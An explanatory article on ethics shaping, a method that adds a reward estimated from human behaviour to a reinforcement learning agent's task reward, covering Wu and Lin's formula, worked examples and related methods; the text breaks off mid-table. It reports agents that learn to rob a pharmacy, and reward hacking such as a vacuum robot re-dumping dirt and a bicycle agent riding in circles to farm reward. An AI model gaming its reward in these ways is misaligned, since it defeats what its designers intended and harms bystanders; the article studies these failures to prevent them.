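# Ethics shaping: adding human ethical feedback to the reward of a reinforcement learning agent

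## Task rewards, shaping rewards and human ethical signals

Ethics shaping is a method for training reinforcement learning agents to do their tasks without acting unethically. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximise the total. The designer sets these rewards to suit the task. For example, a delivery robot might gain points for arriving and lose a point for every step. Ethics shaping adds a second reward, based on how people behave or on what they approve and condemn. Wu and Lin (2018) introduced the method under this name in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and based the second reward on records of ordinary human behaviour.

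Ethics shaping belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. Researchers in this field usually do this by changing the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work published before January 2024, lists 22 papers that alter the reward and eight that alter the agent's rule for choosing actions, with three papers on both lists.

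### A robot with two routes

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, one of a set $S$ of possible situations, and picks an action $a$ from a set $A$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a numerical reward $R(s,a)$. The task reward is the reward the designer writes for the job alone.

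In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of squares. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on every other step, values Wu and Lin used in one of their experiments. The shortcut to the goal takes two steps and crosses one protected square, which people would think it wrong to cross. The detour takes four steps and crosses three ordinary squares.

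| Route | Cells on the way | Reward at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 protected | −1, +20 | 19 |
| Detour | 3 ordinary | −1, −1, −1, +20 | 17 |

The last column holds the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps from zero, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. The table uses $\gamma = 1$, meaning no discounting. This keeps the sums simple, and it is safe here because every run ends after a few steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortcut would return 17 and the detour about 11.9, so discounting would only favor the shortcut.

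A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its general form it gives a probability to each action in each state, $\pi(a \mid s)$; a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state is the special case where one of those probabilities is 1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

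For the robot, the optimal policy is to take the shortcut every time. It wins by 2.

Most learning algorithms get to the optimal policy by estimating how good each action is. The Q-value does this for one action in one state. It is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \pi\Big]$$

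At the start square, the first step of the shortcut has a Q-value of 19 and the first step of the detour has one of 17, provided the robot doesn't turn back. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from a state when the policy makes the choice itself, and the advantage is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage depends on the policy it is compared with. If the robot chooses between the routes by tossing a coin, the starting state has a value of 18, so the shortcut has an advantage of +1 and the detour −1. Under the optimal policy, the shortcut has an advantage of 0 and the detour −2.

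Reward shaping adds an extra term $H$, the shaping reward, during training:

$$R_s(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + H(s,a,s')$$

(Both terms may also depend on the next state, hence the third argument.) Engineers first wanted shaping rewards to speed up learning. An agent whose only reward lies at the end of a long task has to reach it by chance, and intermediate rewards can guide it earlier. For that purpose the extra term should leave the final behaviour unchanged, and one family of such terms, potential-based shaping, guarantees that it does. Ethics shaping is meant to change the final behaviour in cases like the robot's, where the best route under the task reward is the wrong one. The shaping reward may be too small to do this. For example, a reward of −1 for entering the protected cell lowers the shortcut's return to 18, and the robot still takes it.

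### Robbing the pharmacy

The best-known example of the problem comes from Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison at Georgia Tech. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a robot has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacists, or rob the pharmacy and run. Robbery is the fastest and cheapest option, so a robot rewarded only for speed and success will learn to rob.

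The learning algorithm is working correctly in such a case. Queueing and paying take extra steps, each of which carries a penalty, and the designer set no penalty for theft. More training only strengthens the agent's preference for stealing.

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested this in a small simulated town called Pharmacy World, with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring drugs home. It had to request the drugs before buying them but could steal them without any preparation. The team wrote 213 stories of acceptable trips by hand and turned them into rewards. Each new story event earned a base reward of 10, scaled by how many of the stories contained that event, and everything else earned −1. Trained on these rewards, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home.

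Then the team deleted one event at a time from the stories and trained the agent again. The agent still behaved acceptably unless the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs. Without the reward for any one of these, it stole. Pharmacy World is tiny and its builders made theft possible, so the experiment can't show how often a real task reward would lead to something like robbery. It does show that the rewards for the other events gave little protection, since the agent followed them only until it reached the step that no longer had a reward.

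This failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent maximises the reward as written in a way that people consider undesirable (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. That robot fails at its own job and needs a better task reward. The pharmacy robot does its job but harms somebody in the process. Ethics shaping is mainly a remedy for this second kind of failure, where the designer has specified the task correctly but left out everything else.

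A designer could write in the missing penalty for one protected cell, but listing every ethical case would take a lot of work, if it is possible at all. Wu and Lin give the example of a supermarket shopping robot, which should find the groceries but also help elderly customers, assist lost children and report a wet floor. What counts as right can also change with the situation, so a rule that was sound when the designer wrote it may not stay sound. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues add, in *ME*, that aligning an agent through its reward means finding a function that gives the right value to every pair of state and action. A ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves already has 400 pairs.

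### Ethical choice as a hidden part of the world

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed a more ambitious use of reinforcement learning than ethics shaping, two years before that term was introduced. They assumed that there is one true ethical utility function, which rewards the agent for doing right, and that the agent cannot observe it. They treated this function as a hidden part of the environment's state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent holds beliefs about the hidden part of the state, updates them as it makes observations, and may act purely to learn more.

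Their first test case, borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, is called Cake or Death. An agent believes that either baking cakes for people or killing them is ethical, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is ethical, kill three people, worth 3 if killing is ethical, or ask a companion who knows which is ethical. Without asking, baking has an expected value of 0.5 and killing has 1.5. Asking first and then acting on the answer has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the best policy is to ask. In Armstrong's own formulation, the agent's objective was a weighted mixture of the candidate utilities that changed as the agent learned, so the agent could score higher on its current objective by not finding out which utility was correct. The test case removes that incentive by treating the correct utility as fixed but hidden from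 the agent.

In the second case, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and the robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. When there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long way round at 5.7 whatever the person prefers. They value the short way through the flames at 6.5 if the person cares more about the object and at −11 if the person cares more about the robot. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask first, but by their own figures this holds only if the robot puts the chance that the person prefers the object between 62.5 and about 97 per cent. If it starts with an even belief, asking is worth 5.6 on average at best, just under the 5.7 for taking the long way without asking. Above 97 per cent, it should go straight through the fire. An agent of this kind does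 weigh the value of moral information against the penalty for asking, but whether it asks in a given case depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

The framework is more an ideal than a practical method. The three researchers acknowledge that exact solutions are intractable even when the number of steps is limited, and they leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree. Ethics shaping is less ambitious and easier to compute. It keeps the task reward, which the designer knows, and adds a term estimated from human data, so standard algorithms can handle the resulting problem. However, the agent does not represent its uncertainty about what is right and has no reason to ask. Both approaches depend on the quality of what people tell the agent. In Cake or Death, for example, the optimal policy kills three people if the companion answers "death".

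### What people can supply, and at what cost

A human ethical signal can be approval or disapproval of what an agent does, a judgment of a described action, or a record of what a person did. For the robot with two routes, a person could object when it enters the protected cell, read a description of a robot crossing such a cell and judge the action wrong, or walk to the goal by the detour.

Evaluative feedback is a person's approval or disapproval of an action the agent has taken. Giving it takes little skill, since the person has to recognise a bad move but doesn't need to know how to make a good one. It does take attention. In Pharmacy World the agent trained for 200,000 episodes, far more than anyone would watch, so in practice a person comments on a small share of what the agent does. Disapproval also comes after the act. That doesn't matter much in a simulator, but a robot in a real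 building has to cross a cell it should avoid at least once before a person can disapprove.

Judgements of described situations scale far better because they need no agent or environment, only a text or picture and someone willing to give an opinion. The Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks visitors what a malfunctioning self-driving car should do, had drawn 3 million participants by the time of Yu, Shen and colleagues' survey, *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) took its examples from a written collection, the children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*, which is about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one.

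Using such judgements also takes work later, when someone has to connect the descriptions to actions the agent can take. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) used 50 descriptions drawn at random from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral cases. Each was rewritten by hand as a single action for an agent, such as demanding a car from an orphanage because one has worked there for a long time. Automatic matching takes less work but can fail badly. When Harrison and colleagues matched story events to actions by the similarity of their wording, "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, and picking them up without asking is theft. The agent stole the drugs unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to make up for the extra step.

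Yu and colleagues also note that self-reported preferences often fail to match behaviour. They report that people approve of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save more pedestrians, but that more of them want this feature in other people's cars than in their own. They leave open how far the Moral Machine's findings reflect real choices.

Demonstrations avoid that difficulty because they record behaviour: the states a person was in and the actions they took. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for using such records, infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, assuming the person acted optimally or nearly so. Someone who knows both routes and still walks the detour gives up 2 points, so the algorithm can infer that this person's reward function includes a penalty of at least 2 for crossing the protected cell.

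Good demonstrations are hard to collect, however. Harrison and colleagues point out that they usually have to be complete runs through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator must know that environment, and that elderly or disabled people can find it hard to give demonstrations that require physical movement. Wu and Lin add that when demonstrations are hard to collect, they tend to come from a few people, whose habits then affect the result, and that a demonstrator may not know the best way to do the task. Even a flawless demonstration may teach poorly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person making coffee efficiently while a robot watches, which is an inefficient way to teach the robot to get coffee.

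Wu and Lin avoid most of this by not using demonstrations of the task. People shopping or walking around a commercial district produce far more data than people doing a particular task in the supermarket where the robot will work, and Wu and Lin argue that this general data is good enough for ethical purposes. They give no figures for how much effort this saves, though a saving is plausible. Their approach assumes that under normal circumstances most people behave ethically, whatever they are doing.

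## A shaping reward built from ordinary human behaviour

Wu and Lin turn this assumption into a shaping reward by comparing the agent with people. They use records of human behaviour to estimate the human policy, which is the probability that a person would choose each action in a given state. The agent gets a penalty for taking an action that the human policy makes very unlikely if it is more inclined than people are to take it. It gets a bonus for taking an action that the human policy makes very likely if it is less inclined than people are to take it. Otherwise it receives only its task reward.

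### Why they passed over inverse reinforcement learning

The method relies on people having many different goals. In a room, for example, some people head for the door, some head for the window and some wander about. Together they should step on most of the floor, so no harmless direction should be very rare. If nearly everyone avoids one square, their goals can't explain it, and Wu and Lin infer an ethical reason. This inference can be wrong, because people also avoid squares for other reasons, such as a puddle.

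Learning from people with unrelated goals also limits what the agent can learn. Wu and Lin consider only ethical decisions that don't depend on the agent's goal, such as helping an injured person or not hitting animals while driving. Duties specific to a job, such as a pharmacist's duty to check a prescription, would rarely appear in records of people out walking.

Inverse reinforcement learning was the obvious alternative, since it also learns from human behaviour. Wu and Lin note that good demonstrations are hard to collect, and they cite two objections that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz raised in 2017, one of which is that the technique can pick up the unethical habits of the people it learns from. Wu and Lin argue that inverse reinforcement learning has to get both skill and ethics from the same data, whereas their agent gets its skill from the task reward and needs the human data only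 for ethics. The people in the data can therefore be clumsy or aimless. This answers the worry about unskilled demonstrators better than the worry about unethical ones, because the human policy will still contain any bad habit that most of the people in the records share.

The other objection concerns norms that are complex in time. A learner that observes only the current state can't infer a norm that depends on earlier events, such as a duty to return something borrowed, unless the state records the borrowing. Wu and Lin propose keeping each state's data in a queue and updating the human policy as new records arrive, so that the penalties for breaking a norm disappear when the norm does. This handles norms that change over the years, but not the duty to return a borrowed object, because their human policy also depends only on the current state.

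### Estimating the human policy

The data is a list of states, each paired with the action a person took there. Wu and Lin count each pair as one vote for that action, reasoning that people usually consider what they do better than the alternatives. They convert the votes into probabilities with a formula from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), which derived it for a setting where a person watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong".

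The derivation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that every state has exactly one best action and that each label is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. Suppose action $a$ has $u_a$ "right" labels and $v_a$ "wrong" ones. If $a$ is the best action, the "right" labels are correct, and the probability of getting these labels is proportional to $C^{u_a}(1-C)^{v_a}$. If $a$ is not the best action, the "wrong" labels are correct, and the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^{u_a}C^{v_a}$.

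For $a$ to be the single best action, every other action $j$ must fail to be best, so the probability of all the labels in the state is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{labels} \mid a \text{ is best}) \propto C^{u_a}(1-C)^{v_a}\prod_{j\neq a}(1-C)^{u_j}C^{v_j}$$

There is one such product for each action, and they all contain the factor $\prod_j C^{v_j}(1-C)^{v_j}$, where $j$ now runs over every action including $a$. Dividing it out leaves only the difference between "right" and "wrong" labels, $\Delta_{s,a} = u_a - v_a$. If every action was equally likely to be the best before any labels arrived, Bayes' rule then gives

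$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

The last step is to scale these values so that they sum to 1 in each state.

Wu and Lin call $C$ the confidence level of the human feedback and set it to 0.95. At $C = 0.5$, labels are random and the human policy is uniform. Each label counts more as $C$ approaches 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports that, in simulations of a related method, a wrong value of $C$ severely hurt performance.

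Records of behaviour contain only the actions people took, with no labels marking an action as wrong. To imitate a mixture of approval and disapproval, Wu and Lin subtract the average count in a state from each count there, so that the values of $\Delta$ sum to zero. In the example of the robot with two routes, suppose four people have passed through the start square. Two took the first step of the detour, one went in each of the other two harmless directions, and nobody entered the protected cell, so the average count is 1. Because the values of $\Delta$ sum to zero, the formula simplifies to a weight of $(C/(1-C))^{\Delta}$ for each action, which is $19^{\Delta}$ when $C = 0.95$.

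| Action | People | Centred count Δ | Weight | Human policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the detour | 2 | 1 | 19 | 0.9025 |
| Another direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0475 |
| The remaining direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0475 |
| Into the protected cell | 0 | −1 | 1/19 | 0.0025 |

Centring the counts does not change the probabilities, because subtracting the same number from every count in a state multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Using the raw counts 2, 1, 1 and 0 in the formula gives the same four probabilities. In a state that nobody has visited, all the counts are 0, so the weights are equal and the human policy gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25.

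The human policy is much more lopsided than the behaviour it comes from. Half the people took the detour, but the policy gives it a probability of 0.90. The formula calculates the probability that an action is the single best one, and Wu and Lin treat this as the probability that a person would take it. The gap between the two grows as data accumulates. Each extra vote multiplies the odds by 19, so a lead of three votes makes one action 6,859 times as probable as another. If 100 people passed through a square and went in the four directions 30, 26, 24 and 20 times, the formula would give the first direction a probability above 99.99 per cent, even though 70 people went another way.

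The assumption of a single best action also fits badly with the data Wu and Lin want to use, because people with different goals have different best actions in the same square. Their variety is also what made the ethical pattern visible. The assumption suits Griffith and colleagues' setting, where a person judges an agent doing one known task. With a lot of data, chance differences between harmless directions could look as decisive as a taboo. A designer could reduce this problem by using the observed proportions, lowering $C$ or keeping the queue in each state short, but Wu and Lin don't discuss it.

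### A penalty, a bonus or nothing

The agent's policy has to be in the same form before the two can be compared. Wu and Lin compute it from the agent's Q-values with the Boltzmann distribution, which gives better actions a higher probability but never gives any action a probability of zero:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\theta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\theta}}$$

The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the agent favours the best action. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to that action, and at a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely.

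They measure the distance between the agent's policy and the human policy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s) = \sum_{a} \Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s)}{\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It grows large when the agent often does something that people almost never do, because both the ratio inside the logarithm and the probability multiplying it are then large. Swapping the two policies would give a different number.

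The shaping reward is this divergence with a sign and a scale attached:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s) & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a\mid s) > \Pr_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a\mid s) < \tau_n \\[4pt] \;\;\,c_p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s) & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a\mid s) < \Pr_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a\mid s) > \tau_p \\[4pt] \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line covers things an agent should not do but does, such as cutting in line, and the middle line covers things it should do but doesn't, such as stopping for a badly injured person. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is a high probability, so the shaping reward applies only to actions that the human policy makes very unlikely or very likely. Because the human policy exaggerates small differences in how often people chose each action, an action can qualify for the bonus even when only half the people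 chose it. The designer sets the weights of the penalty and the bonus with the multipliers $c_n$ and $c_p$.

All three cases occur in the robot's start square. The shortcut is worth 19 and the detour 17. The other two directions are also worth 17, since the robot can step away, come back and still take the shortcut with two extra steps. With a temperature of 1, the agent enters the protected cell with probability 0.711 and chooses each of the other three directions with probability 0.096. The thresholds, $\tau_n = 0.01$ and $\tau_p = 0.8$, are chosen only for illustration.

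| Action | Agent's policy | Human policy | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the detour | 0.096 | 0.9025 | $+3.94\,c_p$ |
| Another direction | 0.096 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| The remaining direction | 0.096 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Into the protected cell | 0.711 | 0.0025 | $-3.94\,c_n$ |

The protected cell contributes 4.02 to the divergence, the detour subtracts 0.22 and the other two directions together add 0.14, for a total of 3.94. The agent chooses those two directions about twice as often as the human policy does, but the shaping reward doesn't penalise them because their probability under the human policy isn't below the lower threshold. In a cell that no human has visited, every action has a human probability of 0.25, which falls between the two thresholds, so the shaping reward is always zero and the agent gets no ethical guidance there.

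The method computes one divergence for each state, so every penalised action in that state receives the same penalty. An agent that seldom enters the protected cell may still receive a large penalty when it does, simply because its choices among harmless directions differ from people's. If a state had two forbidden actions, one slightly wrong and one terrible, and people avoided both, the method would punish them equally, because the human data records how rarely people do something but not how bad it would be.

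### Three simulated tasks

Wu and Lin tested the method with SARSA, a standard algorithm named after the sequence it learns from (state, action, reward, next state, next action). After each step, the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and action. While learning, it usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one, which is called $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. In each task, Wu and Lin compared SARSA with and without ethics shaping.

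In Grab a Milk, the robot has to cross a room of 10 by 10 squares from one corner to a carton of milk in the opposite corner. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. As in the two-route example, the task reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other step, regardless of the babies. The human data came from simulated walkers who moved at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them, each with probability 0.95.

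In this room 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps, and each has a return of 3, so the task reward gives the robot no reason to prefer one to another. Wu and Lin expected that some routes would avoid the quiet babies while comforting as many crying ones as possible. If one of these is also among the shortest, the robot loses no task reward by taking it, and even a tiny shaping reward would be enough to make the robot choose it. The choice is harder for the robot with two routes, because its ethical route earns 2 points less.

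With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did with plain SARSA, averaged over 1,000 runs. It also comforted more than the simulated walkers did. Wu and Lin explain that a walker reacts only to a baby in the next square, whereas reinforcement learning passes a reward back to earlier steps, so the robot can plan a route past several babies. A separate curve, averaged over 150 runs, suggests that the extra goals did not much slow learning of the main task.

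The babies in this task never change. The robot's state is only its position, so the human policy can learn that a certain square holds a crying baby, but it can't react when a baby starts crying later. *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) extends the task so that any baby may start crying at any step. The number of situations then grows exponentially with the number of babies. With 16 babies, each crying or quiet, there are 65,536 combinations for every position in the room, and a table of votes would need data for all of them.

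Wang and colleagues returned to inverse reinforcement learning to cope with this. Their method assumes that a small number of norms govern behaviour. It learns one reward function for each norm, along with a module that detects which norms apply in the current situation, so the amount of learning required grows in proportion to the number of norms. The method needs expert demonstrations, which Wu and Lin wanted to avoid, but it lets the agent apply what it learned about one crying baby to another.

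In the second task, Driving and Avoiding, the agent drives faster than the other cars on a road where seriously wounded cats sometimes lie in the lanes. It can steer left, steer right or go straight, and it observes its own lane and the distances to the nearest car and the nearest cat in the lanes around it. The task reward subtracts 20 for a collision, adds 0.5 for driving straight, and has no term for cats. Wu and Lin generated the human data with a rule that put avoiding cats first and avoiding other cars second, with some randomness added.

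The two aims can conflict in this task, because the agent sometimes has to hit either a car or a cat. Over 150 runs, Wu and Lin found that the agent hit significantly fewer cats with ethics shaping, with no significant difference in total reward or collisions. Still, changing lane earns only half a point less task reward than going straight, so the agent could avoid most cats with little loss of reward.

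Driving and Rescuing replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. Rescuing a person is more demanding than avoiding a cat because the car must be in one particular lane instead of having a choice. Over 150 runs, the agent with ethics shaping rescued many more people than the agent without it. It had about as many collisions, and its total reward looked slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

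In both driving tasks, an agent drives through the position of a helpless creature, and whether that counts as a harm or a rescue depends entirely on how the simulated people behave. The shaping reward is based only on that behaviour, so data from people who behaved differently would have trained the agent to do the opposite just as easily.

These "humans" were synthetic in all three tasks. Wu and Lin wrote policies that followed the ethical rules nearly all the time, then showed that an agent could learn the rules from the policies' behaviour. The experiments therefore test whether the shaping reward can pass on an ethical pattern already in the data, but not whether ordinary human behaviour contains such a pattern. Random walkers also have no goals that could obscure the pattern. Real shoppers mostly head for the same few doors and shelves, so their records would contain strong regularities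 unrelated to ethics.

The comparison was also favourable because Wu and Lin report the best performance they found for each algorithm across learning rates, discount factors and the multipliers $c_n$ and $c_p$, so it is unclear how much worse the results would have been with poorly chosen values. Choosing the multipliers well also means checking how many babies the robot crosses or how many people it rescues, so the designer must already know what ethical conduct looks like in the task. Tuning on a few known cases is still much less work than writing a rule for every case, but it doesn't free the designer from ethics altogether, as Wu and Lin had hoped it would.

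They also claim that the method makes exploration less dangerous, since the agent receives penalties during training and commits far fewer unethical acts in total than one without shaping. The curves support this for the simulated tasks, though each penalty still comes only after the unethical act.

### A penalty that fades as the agent improves

Unlike the task reward for entering the protected cell, the shaping reward depends on how the robot usually behaves, because the agent's current policy determines both the size of the divergence and whether the penalty applies at all. Wu and Lin do not discuss the consequences of this. The analysis below applies their formula to the robot's start square and has not been tested by experiment.

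Without the bonus and with $c_n = 1$, the first penalty is 3.94, nearly twice the 2 points by which the shortcut beats the detour. If the penalty stayed there, the shortcut would be worth 15.06 and the robot would take the detour. But as the robot learns that the shortcut is worth less, it becomes less inclined to take it, which shrinks the divergence and with it the penalty. The shortcut's value stops falling when it equals 19 minus the penalty it produces, which happens at a penalty of 1.81 and a value of 17.19. That is still more than the detour's 17, so a robot that takes the action with the highest value still crosses the protected cell.

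The table repeats the calculation for larger multipliers, with the temperature at 1 and the other three directions held at 17 to simplify the arithmetic.

| $c_n$ | First penalty | Penalty after learning | Value of the shortcut | Agent's probability of entering the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.94 | 1.81 | 17.2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 7.88 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 31.5 | switches on and off | about 12.1 | about 0.0025 |

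At 2 and above, the shortcut is worth less than the detour, and the robot avoids the protected cell except when it explores. At 8, the shortcut's estimated value no longer settles. The penalty is strong enough to push the robot's probability of entering the cell below the human figure of 0.0025, so the top condition in the formula fails and the penalty drops to zero. The next time the robot explores the shortcut, it receives the full task reward, and its estimate of the shortcut rises. Once its probability of entering the cell is above 0.0025 again, the penalty returns.

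The task reward can therefore keep leading the agent back to the unethical act, up to the rate at which people commit it. Raising $c_n$ can't keep the robot out of the cell entirely, because the penalty stops once the robot's rate falls to the human rate. The temperature also affects how close the robot comes to choosing the shortcut. At a temperature of 1, the penalty stops when the shortcut is worth 4.89 less than the other directions. At a temperature of 0.1, it stops at a gap of 0.49, so a small error in the learned values could make the shortcut look best again.

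Adding the bonus changes the first row of the table. With $c_p = 1$ as well, the detour rises to about 18.3 and the shortcut falls to about 17.7, so the robot takes the detour. The detour earns the bonus because the human policy gives it a probability of 0.90, which is above the threshold. When two or more harmless directions tie for the most votes, each has a human probability of at most 0.5, so no action exceeds the threshold and only the penalty can shape the reward.

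A bonus of fixed size could lead an agent to repeat a good deed for the reward, for example by stepping on and off a crying baby's square. Wu and Lin's bonus reduces this incentive because it shrinks as the agent's policy comes to resemble the human one, and stops once the agent is at least as likely as people to do the act. The agent may still collect many bonuses before then.

A reward that changes with the agent's policy also makes it harder to say what the agent is learning to do. The optimal policy is defined for a fixed reward function, and the usual proofs that algorithms like SARSA find it assume the reward function is fixed. Here each change in the policy changes the reward, and the agent treats the new reward as if the environment had produced it.

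Affinity-based reinforcement learning, which Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a way of giving agents stable virtuous habits, also penalises distance from a model policy but puts the penalty somewhere else. It maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda L$$

where $G$ is the return from the task reward, $L$ is the mean squared difference between the probabilities that the agent's policy and a chosen prior policy give to each action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters. The penalty is part of the objective and covers the agent's policy as a whole, so there is a definite best policy for each $\lambda$ and no step at which the penalty suddenly disappears. In a simulated role-playing game, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ rose and approached the rate in the prior policy.

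This method doesn't get the robot below the human rate either. Suppose the prior is the human policy in the start square, and only the choice there counts, with values of 19, 17, 17 and 17. The best policy then enters the protected cell with probability 0.0325 when $\lambda = 100$ and 0.0055 when $\lambda = 1000$. Ghasemi and Crowley say that choosing $\lambda$ and the prior together can be difficult in complex settings, and they use the weight to trade off competence at the task against moral conformity.

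## When a shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Wu and Lin's penalty weakens as the agent improves. Another kind of shaping reward never changes the optimal policy, however large the penalty. Researchers designed it that way because rewards meant to help an agent learn sometimes taught it the wrong thing. In the standard example, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and kept collecting the reward.

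Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with four squares in a line leading to a goal worth 100. Each move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more than 100 and has no reason to finish.

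### The invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the shaping rewards that avoid this problem. Let $\Phi$ be a function that gives each state a number, called its potential. A shaping reward is potential-based if there is some $\Phi$ for which

$$H(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on every transition. Leaving discounting aside, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. The theorem has two halves:

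- If $H$ is potential-based, adding it to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task reward and the transition probabilities are.
- If $H$ is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with $H$ is optimal without it.

The first half follows from adding up the shaping reward over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

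$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes. The step into $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the step out of it contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the same happens at every state in between, so only the two ends remain. If $G$ is the return from the task reward, the return with shaping is

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

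The policy does not affect the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. In a run that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, the designer has to remove this term by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

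Starting the same sum from any state and action gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. On his line of squares, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the agent still gains 3 for each step forward but loses 3 for each step back. Moving back and forth therefore gives a total reward of −2 every two steps, as it did without shaping.

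### A penalty that the robot gets back

Suppose a designer tries to keep the robot out of the protected cell by giving that cell a potential of $-p$ and every other cell a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot receives a shaping reward of $-p$ when it enters the cell and $+p$ when it leaves.

| Potential of the protected cell | Reward for entering | Reward for leaving to the goal | Return from the shortcut | Return from the detour |
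|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| −10 | −11 | 30 | 19 | 17 |
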